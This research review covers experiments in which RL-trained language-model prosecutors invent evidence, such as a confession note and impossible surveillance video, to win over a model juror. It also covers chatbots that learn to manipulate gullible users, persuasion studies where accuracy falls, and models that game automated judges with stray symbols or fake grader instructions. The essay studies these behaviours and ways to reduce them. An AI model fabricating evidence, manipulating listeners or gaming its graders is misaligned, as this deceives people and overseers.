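The cases come from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, whose published records run from 1674 to 1913. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) turned the transcripts into games by having a language model break each trial into short items of evidence. Thirty-five crowdworkers checked a sample and rated the quality of the annotations 4.63 out of 7 on average.

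Wei and colleagues used 1,121 cases for training and 100 for testing. The prosecutors were versions of Qwen3 with four and eight billion parameters. In each game, the prosecutor reads a summary of the case and the list of evidence, then has three turns to argue for a conviction. After each turn, the juror states a probability of guilt, a short explanation and a verdict, and the prosecutor sees this reply before arguing again. The reward for a game is

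reward = (final belief in guilt − starting belief) + 0.1 × format score

The format score rewards the model for setting out its reasoning and argument in the required form. The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model play the same case several times and makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The juror's starting belief is the same in all of these attempts, so subtracting it does not affect which one scores highest. Apart from the format score, the ranking depends only on how sure of guilt the juror is at the end. The reward does not depend on whether the prosecutor's claims are true.

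The prosecutor's instructions are to maximise the chance of a conviction and to "be honest about what you present". The juror cannot see the evidence list. According to its prompt, the prosecutor may hold evidence back, but whatever it does reveal is "always true". A juror that follows these instructions has to believe an invented confession. The reward model in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment similarly scored quotations without seeing the passage.

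The fixed list makes it possible to count fabrications. In an open debate, someone would have to research each claim, but here claims can be checked against the list. An auditor, which is the same model as the juror, does this by picking out specific facts in the prosecutor's arguments that are not on the list, such as a named person, a document, a date or a number. It does not count inferences, exaggerations, remarks about missing evidence or doubtful cases. It counts each invented fact separately, so one imaginary document can produce several fabricated claims.

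The auditor also looks for ten other kinds of misconduct, some that distort the facts and some that pressure the juror. They include misrepresenting a real item, misstating the burden of proof and "belief coercion", or telling the juror what probability or verdict to reach. This last category is broad, since human prosecutors routinely ask for convictions.

### The effect of a harder juror

The neutral juror's belief in guilt starts at 0.5, and the stubborn juror's starts at 0.1. After 100 training steps, the smaller prosecutor used false information in 73% of games when trained against the neutral juror and in nearly all games when trained against the stubborn one. Against the stubborn juror, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six.

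The table shows how far the prosecutors moved the stubborn juror, with the final beliefs worked out from the starting belief of 0.1.

| Prosecutor | Average shift, before → after training | Average final belief, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Four billion parameters | 0.49 → 0.86 | 0.59 → 0.96 |
| Eight billion parameters | 0.37 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.96 |

With an average final belief of 0.96, the juror can have ended at or below 0.5 in at most 8% of games, so the trained prosecutors won almost every case, whatever the real evidence was like. Wei and colleagues do not compare the juror's verdicts with the historical ones, so the false acceptance rate is unknown. But the juror can hardly have been telling strong cases from weak ones if it was convinced nearly every time.

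A hypothetical example shows why a doubtful juror might encourage fabrication. Suppose the real evidence in a case multiplies the odds of guilt by nine, and a made-up confession would multiply them by nine again. Both jurors follow Bayes' rule, as instructed in their prompts.

| Juror | Starting belief | After the real evidence | After the made-up confession | Gain from the confession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
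| Neutral | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Stubborn | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

An honest prosecutor already earns most of the available reward with the neutral juror. The confession adds more than four times as much reward with the stubborn juror as with the neutral one. GRPO normally rescales rewards within each group of attempts, so the raw size of the gain matters less than it appears to in the table. But random differences between attempts can still hide a small gain more easily than a large one.

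Besides having a lower starting belief, the stubborn juror is prompted to discount vague or merely rhetorical arguments and to hold out for specific, corroborated proof. A prosecutor with weak evidence can meet that demand only by making things up. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this demand from the effect of the lower starting belief.

In one game, George Ackerman and David Gutteridge stood accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. After the first turn, the juror put the probability of guilt at 0.45 and objected that there was no eyewitness to the theft and no confession. In its reasoning, the prosecutor noted these gaps. It then cited a note in Gutteridge's handwriting ("I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell.") and surveillance video involving a public house. The video could not have existed, because no trial in the collection took place after 1913.

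The prosecutor changed its message when the juror doubted it, as liars do in interpersonal deception theory. But those liars tend to become brief and vague, whereas the prosecutor became more specific. It could do so safely because the juror could not check the details. The juror doubted whether the evidence was strong enough, but its instructions ruled out doubting whether the evidence was real, so it was not suspicious in the theory's sense.

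Doubt also had a longer-lasting effect here than in a human interview. Besides influencing the prosecutor's next turn, it influenced which attempts earned the most reward and so became more common in later games. The prosecutors also fabricated more when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, tasks they had not trained on, and the larger model's count of fabrications more than doubled. Wei and colleagues do not report testing a prosecutor trained with one juror on the other, which would help to separate learned habit from reaction to the current juror.

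A single model can also learn to treat different judges differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on approval from simulated users, some of whom rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. The users' background descriptions hinted at who was gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while still giving the others appropriate advice.

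In that study, the worst behaviour was directed at the people who were easiest to manipulate, while in Wei and colleagues' study it was directed at the juror who was hardest to convince. The reward explains both results. Harmful encouragement won approval only from the users who wanted it, and false evidence was rewarded most with a juror who demanded proof and assumed all evidence was genuine.

### Which tactics moved the juror

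Wei and colleagues also measured which tactics were associated with larger shifts in belief. They collected 8,800 games in which the two models argued the test cases before the stubborn juror. Their classification has 42 tactics, 31 of them legitimate. They used some prompts that limited the prosecutor to a single tactic, so that rare tactics would appear often enough to study.

Some cases are easier to win than others, and some combinations of model and prompt make better prosecutors. The researchers removed both kinds of average difference from the final beliefs and from the record of which tactics appeared in each game, then correlated the remaining variation in the two. Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information were among the tactics most positively correlated with final beliefs, and training had also increased these three the most.

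Some legitimate tactics, including logical appeal and anchoring, were also associated with larger shifts. Logical appeal is the clearer example, because not everyone would call it honest to anchor, which means using the first piece of information as a reference point for what follows. Wei and colleagues conclude that the reward does not distinguish good tactics from bad, so training can favour whichever effective tactics are easiest to find. The evidence list may have further encouraged fabrication, since a prosecutor can run out of real evidence but can always invent more.

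These correlations do not show that a tactic caused the shift. In one forgery case, the juror's belief in guilt had already reached 0.92 before the last turn, when the prosecutor announced that the probability of guilt was "98% or higher", so at least some of the coercion came after the belief was high. The bias could run the other way for fabrication, because a prosecutor who is failing to persuade has more reason to invent something.

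More detailed feedback would not necessarily solve the problem. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) points out that a reward based only on the outcome does not show why a conversation succeeded. Its method estimates how persuaded the listener is after every turn and rewards the sender accordingly, which made senders more persuasive. Such a reward could identify the turn that persuaded the juror, but it would credit a false confession as much as a true one.

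### Did the prosecutor know it was inventing evidence?

Wei and colleagues count a fabrication as deception if the model recognises that the claim has no support and presents it anyway, and as hallucination if the model takes the claim to be genuine. To find out which was happening, they extracted 100 fabricated claims from each model before training, halfway through and at the end. They then asked the model at each stage whether each claim was a true fact about the case.

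They asked the model in two ways. In the direct version, the model saw the case and the evidence list without being given a role. In the second version, they replayed the trial up to the turn containing the fabrication and had the judge interrupt with a question that the prosecutor must answer truthfully.

They found three patterns:

- Claims invented later in training were easier to recognise as false.
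- Shown the same claims, models from later in training accepted more of them as true.
- Models made more mistakes when they answered as the prosecutor.

Wei and colleagues conclude that a model's fabrications include both deception and hallucination, and that training weakens the model's ability to recognise them. The test supports the first conclusion better than the second. It included no genuine evidence for comparison, only fabricated claims, so errors could have risen because the model accepted all claims more readily, rather than because it got worse at telling real ones from fabricated ones.

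The model's errors as prosecutor are also ambiguous. Wei and colleagues interpret them as hallucination under pressure, but a prosecutor that was knowingly lying might well stick to the lie when the judge asked. Some claims may also be hard to classify. The example given for the test is that no one reported seeing a phantom on a certain night. This is a statement about missing evidence, and under the auditor's instructions such statements do not count as fabrications.

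The prosecutors' written reasoning suggests a third possibility, the indifference to truth that *Machine Bullshit* examines. In the forgery case, the prosecutor identified what would remove the juror's remaining doubt, including a handwriting expert, bank records and a confession under oath, and then presented such evidence as real. In its reasoning, it never said that the items were false or checked whether they were on the list of evidence.

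But written reasoning is weak evidence of what a model is doing. Williams and colleagues found that training on user feedback distorted their models' reasoning towards justifying whatever had earned reward, which they call "RL-induced motivated reasoning".

When asked directly, the models could recognise some of their inventions as false, but this does not show that the recognition played any part while they were writing, as Burgoon's definition of a deceiver would require. "Fabrication" is therefore a safer word than "deception" for most of what the auditor counted.

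Another approach is to measure deception by its effect on the listener. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, note that philosophers disagree about whether deception requires intent. Their measure, belief misalignment, is how much further the listener's beliefs are from the truth after the conversation than before. It treats a lie and an honest mistake alike if they mislead the listener equally. Belief misalignment correlated with people's ratings of deceptiveness at 0.79, higher than four alternative measures, including a count of false statements (0.61).

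### Rules, penalties and better detection

Wei and colleagues first gave the prosecutor a prompt that defined all 42 tactics and banned the 11 kinds of misconduct. This reduced the number used per game by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger one. They also fine-tuned the models on 614 games that the auditor had found free of misconduct. With examples written by GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, the reductions were 45% and 16%.

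These gains faded once training on the juror's belief began, although the models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini's examples stayed somewhat more honest. In one game, the prosecutor promised "no false claims or misrepresentation" in its reasoning, then presented an invented letter in its argument and said that estate records confirmed it.

The second remedy subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of misconduct the auditor found. The stubborn juror's belief can rise by at most 0.9, so three kinds of misconduct cancel out even a perfect result. The table shows the changes after 200 steps of training with this penalty.

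| Preparation | Model size | Misconduct per game | Belief shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules only | Four billion | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| Written rules only | Eight billion | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| Rules and GPT-5.4-mini's examples | Four billion | −72.1% | +31.0% |
| Rules and GPT-5.4-mini's examples | Eight billion | −60.5% | +48.5% |

Without the penalty or the written rules, training had raised the belief shift by about 76% in the smaller model and 132% in the larger one. The penalty therefore made the gain in persuasion much smaller, though the prosecutors still improved. With GPT-5.4-mini's examples, both models balanced persuasion and misconduct similarly to GPT-5.4-mini and the larger GPT-5.5.

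The penalty reduced pressure on the juror more than it reduced distortion of the facts. This may be partly because it applies only once for each kind of misconduct, so a prosecutor receives the same penalty for inventing six facts as for inventing one.

The penalty-trained prosecutor also argued the case of the stolen bag. It raised the juror's belief from 0.10 to 0.35 in the first turn and to 0.82 in the second, without making up a note or video. But the second turn mostly repeated evidence from the first, which should hardly affect a juror that follows Bayes' rule. Even without the listed kinds of misconduct, a prosecutor can still win because of a weakness in the juror, which in this case was swayed by repetition.

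For the last remedy, Wei and colleagues tested whether prosecutors would fabricate less if they were better at recognising fabrications. During training, the models also practised telling fabricated claims from genuine ones. Some of the fabrications were genuine items with one detail changed, so the models could not rely on length or style. The models became almost perfect at identifying fabrications, but used about as many kinds of misconduct as before. The penalty, by contrast, reduced misconduct without improving recognition much.

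If the prosecutors had fabricated mainly because they could not tell invented evidence from real, the extra practice should have helped more. The result also strengthens the case for calling these models deceptive, because they could identify invented evidence when asked and still engaged in misconduct. But the result is a count of the kinds of misconduct, so it would not show a drop from six fabricated claims to two.

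Abdulhai and colleagues penalised a model for misleading its listener rather than for using any of a list of tactics. The model, a Llama with eight billion parameters, tried to persuade a buyer to view a house. When it was trained to keep the buyer's beliefs close to the truth, belief misalignment was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version. Its score on the sales task was about a quarter lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53, though the researchers describe this as no significant sacrifice.

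Fine-tuning on filtered conversations did better on the sales task, scoring 0.52 with a misalignment of 0.25. This is compatible with Wei and colleagues' result, because their clean examples lost much of their effect only when further training rewarded persuasion alone. Both penalties also depend on knowing the facts in advance, from a list of evidence or of the house's features, and most real conversations come with no such list.

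### Jurors and auditors that are models

The auditor both supplied the penalty and measured the results, so the prosecutors might have learned to hide misconduct from it. Williams and colleagues found that using a model to filter out bad conversations during training sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, doctoral students reviewed the auditor's verdicts on 30 games and agreed with 95% of them. Two of the four models sampled had trained with the penalty, so this agreement is some reassurance that the improvement was real.

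The same check provides weaker evidence for the rise in fabrication. It included no games from a prosecutor trained only on the juror's belief, which was the kind that fabricated most. The students also saw the auditor's verdicts before giving their own, and they reviewed whether a tactic was present, not how many claims were false. Confirming the most blatant examples, such as the surveillance video, doesn't take an expert, but the figure of six per game depends on the auditor alone.

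The juror is a weaker stand-in for a person. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, asked eight models to predict which replies had changed someone's mind on an online forum where people state whether an argument has done so. The models' agreement with the people, corrected for chance, was between 0.08 and 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The models gave too much weight to signs of credibility, such as expertise or references to authorities, and too little to emotional appeals. A prosecutor trained to persuade such a juror may learn to invent experts and documents when something else would have persuaded a human jury.

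Wei and colleagues repeated their tests of the remedies with a second juror, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and found similar trade-offs. This is only limited evidence that the results would hold for human jurors, because Chen and colleagues also found that models agree with one another considerably more than with people. A human juror could also question whether the prosecutor had made up the evidence, but the model juror was instructed not to.

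## Human audiences of models selected for persuasiveness

Wei and colleagues' juror was a model instructed to treat every piece of evidence as real. People are free to doubt what a model tells them, and two research teams have tested how people respond to messages selected for persuasiveness. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, studied political opinions. Selecting messages for persuasiveness changed more minds, but the model's claims became slightly less accurate. Khan and colleagues studied questions with a known answer, and their judges did much better when a second model argued the other side.

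### Selecting replies that change opinions

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 participants in the UK, counting people once for each experiment they joined. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 models, and then rated their agreement again. The models had instructions to argue for a set position, and the conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The persuasive effect is the difference between these participants' final ratings and those of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

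To make models more persuasive, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. Zhou's experiment also used this method, called best-of-N selection, but here the score was learned from people's reactions. As in Wei and colleagues' experiment, the score did not depend on whether the claims were true.

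The table shows results for two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. It also covers a second method, in which the models were fine-tuned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations.

| Method | Change in persuasive effect | Change in share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting replies with the reward model | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
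| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |

Without either method, the models moved opinions by 7.3 points, so selection increased their effect by about a third. The preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues reports that the smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Selection helped commercial models much less, adding an average of 0.63 points to an effect of 9.8. The researchers suggest that these models' candidate replies were too similar for selection to make much difference.

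*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports the opposite result for imitation. Fine-tuning on persuasive data increased people's attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations, and further training on preferences added nothing. The researchers did not preregister their analysis. It is unclear from the two studies which method is more effective in general.

### More claims and more errors

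A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. On a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The 2.22-point fall in accuracy under selection is small, but Hackenburg and colleagues found a much larger one between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI's training methods are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether training on approval caused the difference.

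The number of checkable claims was the best predictor of how persuasive a model was. A prompt that asked for facts and evidence was 27% more persuasive than one that only told the model to be as persuasive as possible. When prompted for facts and evidence, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts, but the share of claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

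False claims might be especially persuasive, or they might become more common as a model makes more claims. To test this, the researchers told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it did not become more persuasive. This favours the second explanation, though such a small increase is a weak test of the first. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government institute where several of the researchers work, suggests that models run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker material.

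Persuasiveness and accuracy do not always conflict. When models of different sizes received the same conversational training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

The researchers also estimated that conversations combining the most persuasive models, prompts and training methods moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. These conversations contained 22.5 checkable claims, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average conversation contained 5.6, with 16% inaccurate. That works out to about seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one, and about 16 accurate claims instead of five.

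The experiments do not show which of these claims people believed. A view on tax or immigration policy cannot be scored as correct or incorrect, and someone may change it because of the accurate claims, the inaccurate ones or both. The results therefore cannot be used to calculate a false acceptance rate or measure discernment.

In a later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with human persuaders, including champion debaters, and asked listeners whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The answers had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners feeling that they had learned a lot. These results suggest that listeners may have noticed few of the errors, although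 they were asked for an overall impression of their partner, not a verdict on each claim.

With only a prompt asking for facts and no selection of replies, these models still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. When a model was limited to messages of human length, sent at human speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. The limit also reduced the number of words, so this result does not show that the claims alone made the difference.

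### A single adviser on questions with known answers

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured how often people accept a false answer from a persuasive model. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which was prompted to argue for an assigned answer as effectively as possible.

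On the fifth question, the model always disagreed with the student. Students switched to its answer 82% of the time when it was false and 76% of the time when it was true. The difference was not statistically significant, so students were no better than chance at telling true answers from false ones.

The researchers had picked questions the students felt unsure about, which made persuasion easier. They calculated from the students' stated confidence that about 40% would have switched by chance. Across all four experiments, true answers had an advantage only when people were already very confident in their own answer. A judge who knows something about the subject can check the argument against that knowledge.

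The judges in Khan and colleagues' study could not read the story, but the software marked genuine quotations for them. They read arguments from either a single adviser, whose answer was correct half the time, or two debaters defending opposite answers. The researchers limited both formats to three rounds and 900 words in total, so debate's advantage did not come simply from giving judges more to read.

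GPT-4-Turbo generated 16 candidates for each argument, and a model without access to the story selected the most persuasive one. In the main test, 21 people made 953 judgements on 47 questions. They chose the right answer 78% of the time with a single adviser, 88% with two debaters, and 60% with no arguments.

The 78% accuracy is an average over correct and incorrect advisers, and judges made more mistakes with the incorrect ones. The false acceptance rate must therefore have been above 22%, the overall error rate. It cannot have been much above 44%, which is what it would have been if judges had made all their mistakes with incorrect advisers.

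### What an opponent and checked quotations change

Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of every wrong judgement. In 74% of the mistakes with a single adviser, the judge had failed to draw out the key evidence. The adviser quoted genuine lines that seemed to support its answer and avoided those that would have disproved it. In only 14% of the mistakes had the judge accepted an adviser's answer without plausible evidence.

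Asking questions often did not help judges, because an adviser can keep avoiding the damaging line. A judge who hears no contrary evidence cannot tell whether none exists or the adviser is hiding it. Selecting advisers only for persuasiveness favours those that are best at hiding such evidence.

An opponent makes this tactic risky. In Wen and colleagues' example about the Martians, an opponent could have pointed out that the "smelly" speaker came from Earth. From the second round on, the debaters had read each other's earlier arguments, so a candidate could be persuasive because it answered an objection. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the correct answer chose its quotations badly, which was the most common problem. Making that debater more persuasive would help the judge.

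The opponent could do this only with a check on quotations. Without one, Khan and colleagues note, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which that answer was right, and the judge would have no way to choose between the two versions. In tests with model judges, accuracy fell in both formats when the arguments came without quotations. It was highest when the debaters or adviser were limited to quotations, which suggests that free argument helped the wrong side more than the right one.

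The evidence that *stronger* selection helps in debates also comes from model judges, whose accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive. This is the opposite of the result with single advisers. The closest comparison with human judges uses two weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. As expected, people were less accurate after debates between these models than after debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo. But the models differ in more than persuasiveness, and each test used different questions.

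The researchers also ran several smaller experiments with people while developing the method. Some used GPT-4 models with no selection, and others used the best of four or 16 candidate arguments. Accuracy in debates that people only read stayed between 86% and 92%. People were clearly more accurate with two debaters than with one adviser, but these results do not show that selecting more persuasive arguments improved their accuracy.

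### Later debates with human judges

Most later studies of human judges vary the number of speakers without selecting their arguments for persuasiveness. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. The speakers were copies of GPT-4o with reference sources to cite. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and went from 61.4% to 60.0% after a conversation with a single adviser. Debate had a clear advantage of about 15 points among people with mainstream beliefs, but its advantage among sceptics was smaller and not statistically significant.

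The paper breaks down the single-adviser results by whether the adviser was correct and whether the judge already agreed with it. Readers can calculate from these figures how often judges held the adviser's position before and after the conversation.

| Adviser's position | Judges agreeing before | Judges agreeing after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 84% |
| Wrong | 39% | 63% |

False acceptance after the conversation was therefore 63%. In signal detection terms, d′ hardly changed, from 0.58 to 0.67, while c fell from about 0 to −0.66. The adviser barely affected people's ability to tell whether it was right, but made them much more willing to agree with it either way.

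The comparison with debate depends on the adviser being wrong half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that this can make a single adviser look artificially weak, because it has to defend answers it would not normally endorse. If Rahman and colleagues' judges kept accepting 84% of correct advice and 63% of wrong advice, they would match their accuracy in debates once the adviser was right about 70% of the time. If the adviser was right 90% of the time, their accuracy would be about 79%. So a reliable adviser can be more useful than a debate on average and still mislead most of the people it advises wrongly.

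In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) removed another advantage that Khan and colleagues' debaters had, a source text hidden from the judge. The new debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and they argued about scientific and technological developments that few people know about, such as mirror life. Human judges' accuracy rose significantly after a debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after they heard from a single adviser.

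This supports debate less than it first appears to. People who ignored the debate and guessed would have been right 50% of the time, which would account for about half of the improvement. Judging from the percentages, about 92 people judged debates and 80 judged a single adviser. With groups of this size, the difference between 57.6% and either 50% or 48.8% is not statistically significant. Accuracy rose to 65.3% when the researchers combined several people's judgements and gave more weight to confident ones.

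It is also unclear how much the debaters' replies to each other matter. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier study in which the strongest alternative to debate was "double consultancy", where the judge hears from an adviser for each answer. Much of the benefit of debate may therefore come from hearing a case for both answers.

### How strong the selection was

The two main studies used similar amounts of selection, but they selected for different things and gave people different ways to check.

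| | Hackenburg and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Selected for | Predicted change in a person's opinion | A model's view of which argument is most persuasive |
| Candidates | 12 or 20 per reply | 16 per argument |
| Help with checking | None built into the chat | Verified quotations and, in debates, an opponent |
| Outcome measured | Opinion change and accuracy of claims | Whether the judge chose the right answer |

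Khan and colleagues therefore showed people only arguments that had been selected to match a model's preferences. Their follow-up test suggests that the difference between model and human judges matters. Model judges had rated one of the two weaker models in that test well above the other, but people's results with the two were very similar.

Choosing among 16 candidates also can't shift a model's answers as much as training can. If a model gives a certain kind of answer with probability p, selection can raise that probability to at most 1 − (1 − p)^16, so an answer that starts at 2% can reach about 28%. In the earlier example with three possible answers, training with a very small penalty raised an answer from 2% to nearly 100%.

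Neither study shows what people would accept from a model after that much optimisation, even with an opponent present. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained debaters against a model judge and found that debate reduced reward hacking. The researchers still expect debaters to learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them, for example by limiting argument length.

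## Which flaw of an automated judge is exploited first

Before training a model against an automated judge, a developer can test the judge by showing it many kinds of wrong answers and recording which ones it accepts. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that such tests poorly predict what happens in training.

Huang and colleagues used language models as judges, which compared answers to mathematics problems with the correct answers. One judge, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, often accepted worthless answers such as stray symbols, but the model trained against it never exploited this. They then fine-tuned the same judge on labelled examples, which made it more accurate. After about 450 steps of training against the improved judge, the reward rose sharply, while GPT-4o, used as a check, found fewer and fewer correct answers. The model had learned to reply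 with a single bracket or a long run of gibberish.

Huang and colleagues suspected that their model had been too weak to find the first judge's flaws. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) offers a more specific explanation. Testing a judge measures what it will accept, but a model earns reward only for what it writes.

### Exposure

Training can reinforce a worthless pattern only when the model produces it and the judge accepts it. Suppose the model writes N outputs per training step, a share p of them show the pattern, and the judge accepts a share f of those. On average, the pattern then earns

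exposure = N × p × f

rewards per step. Here f is the judge's false acceptance rate for that pattern. Developers can measure both p and f before training starts, p by sampling the starting model and f by testing the judge. Lyu and colleagues predicted that the pattern with the highest exposure would be the first one the model exploits.

In an invented example, the model writes 256 outputs per step and has two bad habits.

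| Invented pattern | Share of outputs | Accepted by the judge | Rewards per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 20% | 2.0 |
| B | 1.2% | 90% | 2.8 |

The model should exploit pattern B first, although it writes pattern A more than three times as often. If B made up only 0.8% of outputs, the model would earn about 1.8 rewards per step from it, and A would have the higher exposure. The order therefore depends on both the judge's weakness and the model's habits.

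This is close to common sense, but it could easily have failed in practice, because both measurements describe the model before training, and training changes the model at every step.

### Thirty-six training runs

Lyu and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers. They tracked 14 kinds of worthless answer that contain no real mathematics, including stray symbols, bare assertions that the answer is correct, and text written to look like an instruction to the grader. They took 13 of the 14 from Huang and colleagues.

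The model wrote such things on its own in only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers, so even a judge that accepted all of them would have given out fewer than 0.03 rewards per step. The researchers therefore taught the model the patterns before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning it on 2,000 examples, most of them its own correct answers and about a quarter of them worthless strings. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares across three versions of the model so that every pattern had each share once. A judge's false acceptance rate for a pattern stayed the same across the versions, while the model's tendency to write it changed.

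The 36 main runs used seven judges. Four judges graded all three versions on both a hard and an easy set of problems, in 24 runs. The other three graded all three versions on only the hard set, in nine runs. The remaining three runs were controls that used a model with nothing planted. Each run lasted 300 steps of GRPO, the algorithm that Wei and colleagues used for their prosecutors, and the judge's verdict was the only reward. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited once wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive checks.

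Exploitation occurred in 12 runs. The table shows how often each measure, recorded before training, picked out the pattern that came first.

| Measure | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 |
| Judge's false acceptance rate alone | 6 of 12 |
| Model's rate of producing the pattern alone | 2 of 12 |

In five of the 12 runs, the first pattern ranked highest on neither factor and could be identified only by the product of the two. The runs started from only three fine-tuned models, so they amount to fewer than 12 independent tests.

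Exposure has a smaller advantage over the false acceptance rate in predicting whether a model exploits a given pattern at all. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, exposure scored 0.974 and the false acceptance rate alone scored 0.937. Most patterns fool a given judge so rarely that a test of the judge can already rule them out. The judge's overall accuracy scored 0.379, worse than chance, but this may be an accident because the comparison included only four judges.

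Exposure also predicted how soon patterns were exploited, and those with twice the exposure took about half as long. Patterns had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before they counted as exploited. The researchers' fitted line predicts that pattern B in the invented example would be exploited around step 99, with a 90% range from roughly step 50 to step 190. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 was exploited in the main runs. That threshold came from the first four judges and correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of the nine runs with the other three judges.

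### Two patterns at a time

Normally, far fewer than a quarter of the examples in fine-tuning data are junk, so Lyu and colleagues ran six more tests with only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure would contradict one of the simpler predictions, and ran each pair twice. The table shows the first run of each pair.

| Pair | Pattern | Share of outputs | False acceptance rate | Exposure |
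|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim of expertise | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 |
| 1 | Claim that a proof exists | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 |
| 2 | Stray symbol | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 |
| 2 | Opening phrase with no answer | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 |
| 3 | Claim that a proof exists | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 |
| 3 | Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 |

In all six runs, the model exploited the pattern with the higher exposure first. In the first two pairs, the judge accepted that pattern less often than the other, and in the third, the model wrote it less often. Exploitation always began within the predicted window but earlier than the central estimate.

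In each case, the pattern exploited first had more than twice the exposure of the other, whereas the two patterns in the invented example differ in exposure by a factor of only about 1.35.

The results also help explain the difference between Huang and colleagues' two judges. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting models against both. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone bracket on 63% of problems and the original judge on 13%. On hard problems, the models exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one, the only run against the original in which the highest exposure passed 1.92. Huang and colleagues' tests hid most of this difference because they averaged over many stray symbols, giving the two judges scores of 29.5% and 23.6%. A model in training writes some symbols more often than others, so the judge's reaction to the string the model favours matters more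 than the average. The explanation is partial because nobody knows how often Huang and colleagues' own model wrote that string before training.

### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

The hard set contained problems that the untrained model had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and the easy set contained problems it had solved five to seven times. In seven of 12 matched pairs of runs, the model exploited the judge on the hard set but not on the easy one. The reverse never happened. Some patterns on the easy set did not spread despite exposures as high as 9.4.

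The reason lies in how GRPO turns rewards into changes. The model answers the same problem eight times. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that answer. If the judge gives 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, and accepts a share q of the group, the average is q and the standard deviation is √(8q(1 − q)/7). An accepted answer then has

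advantage = √(7(1 − q) / 8q)

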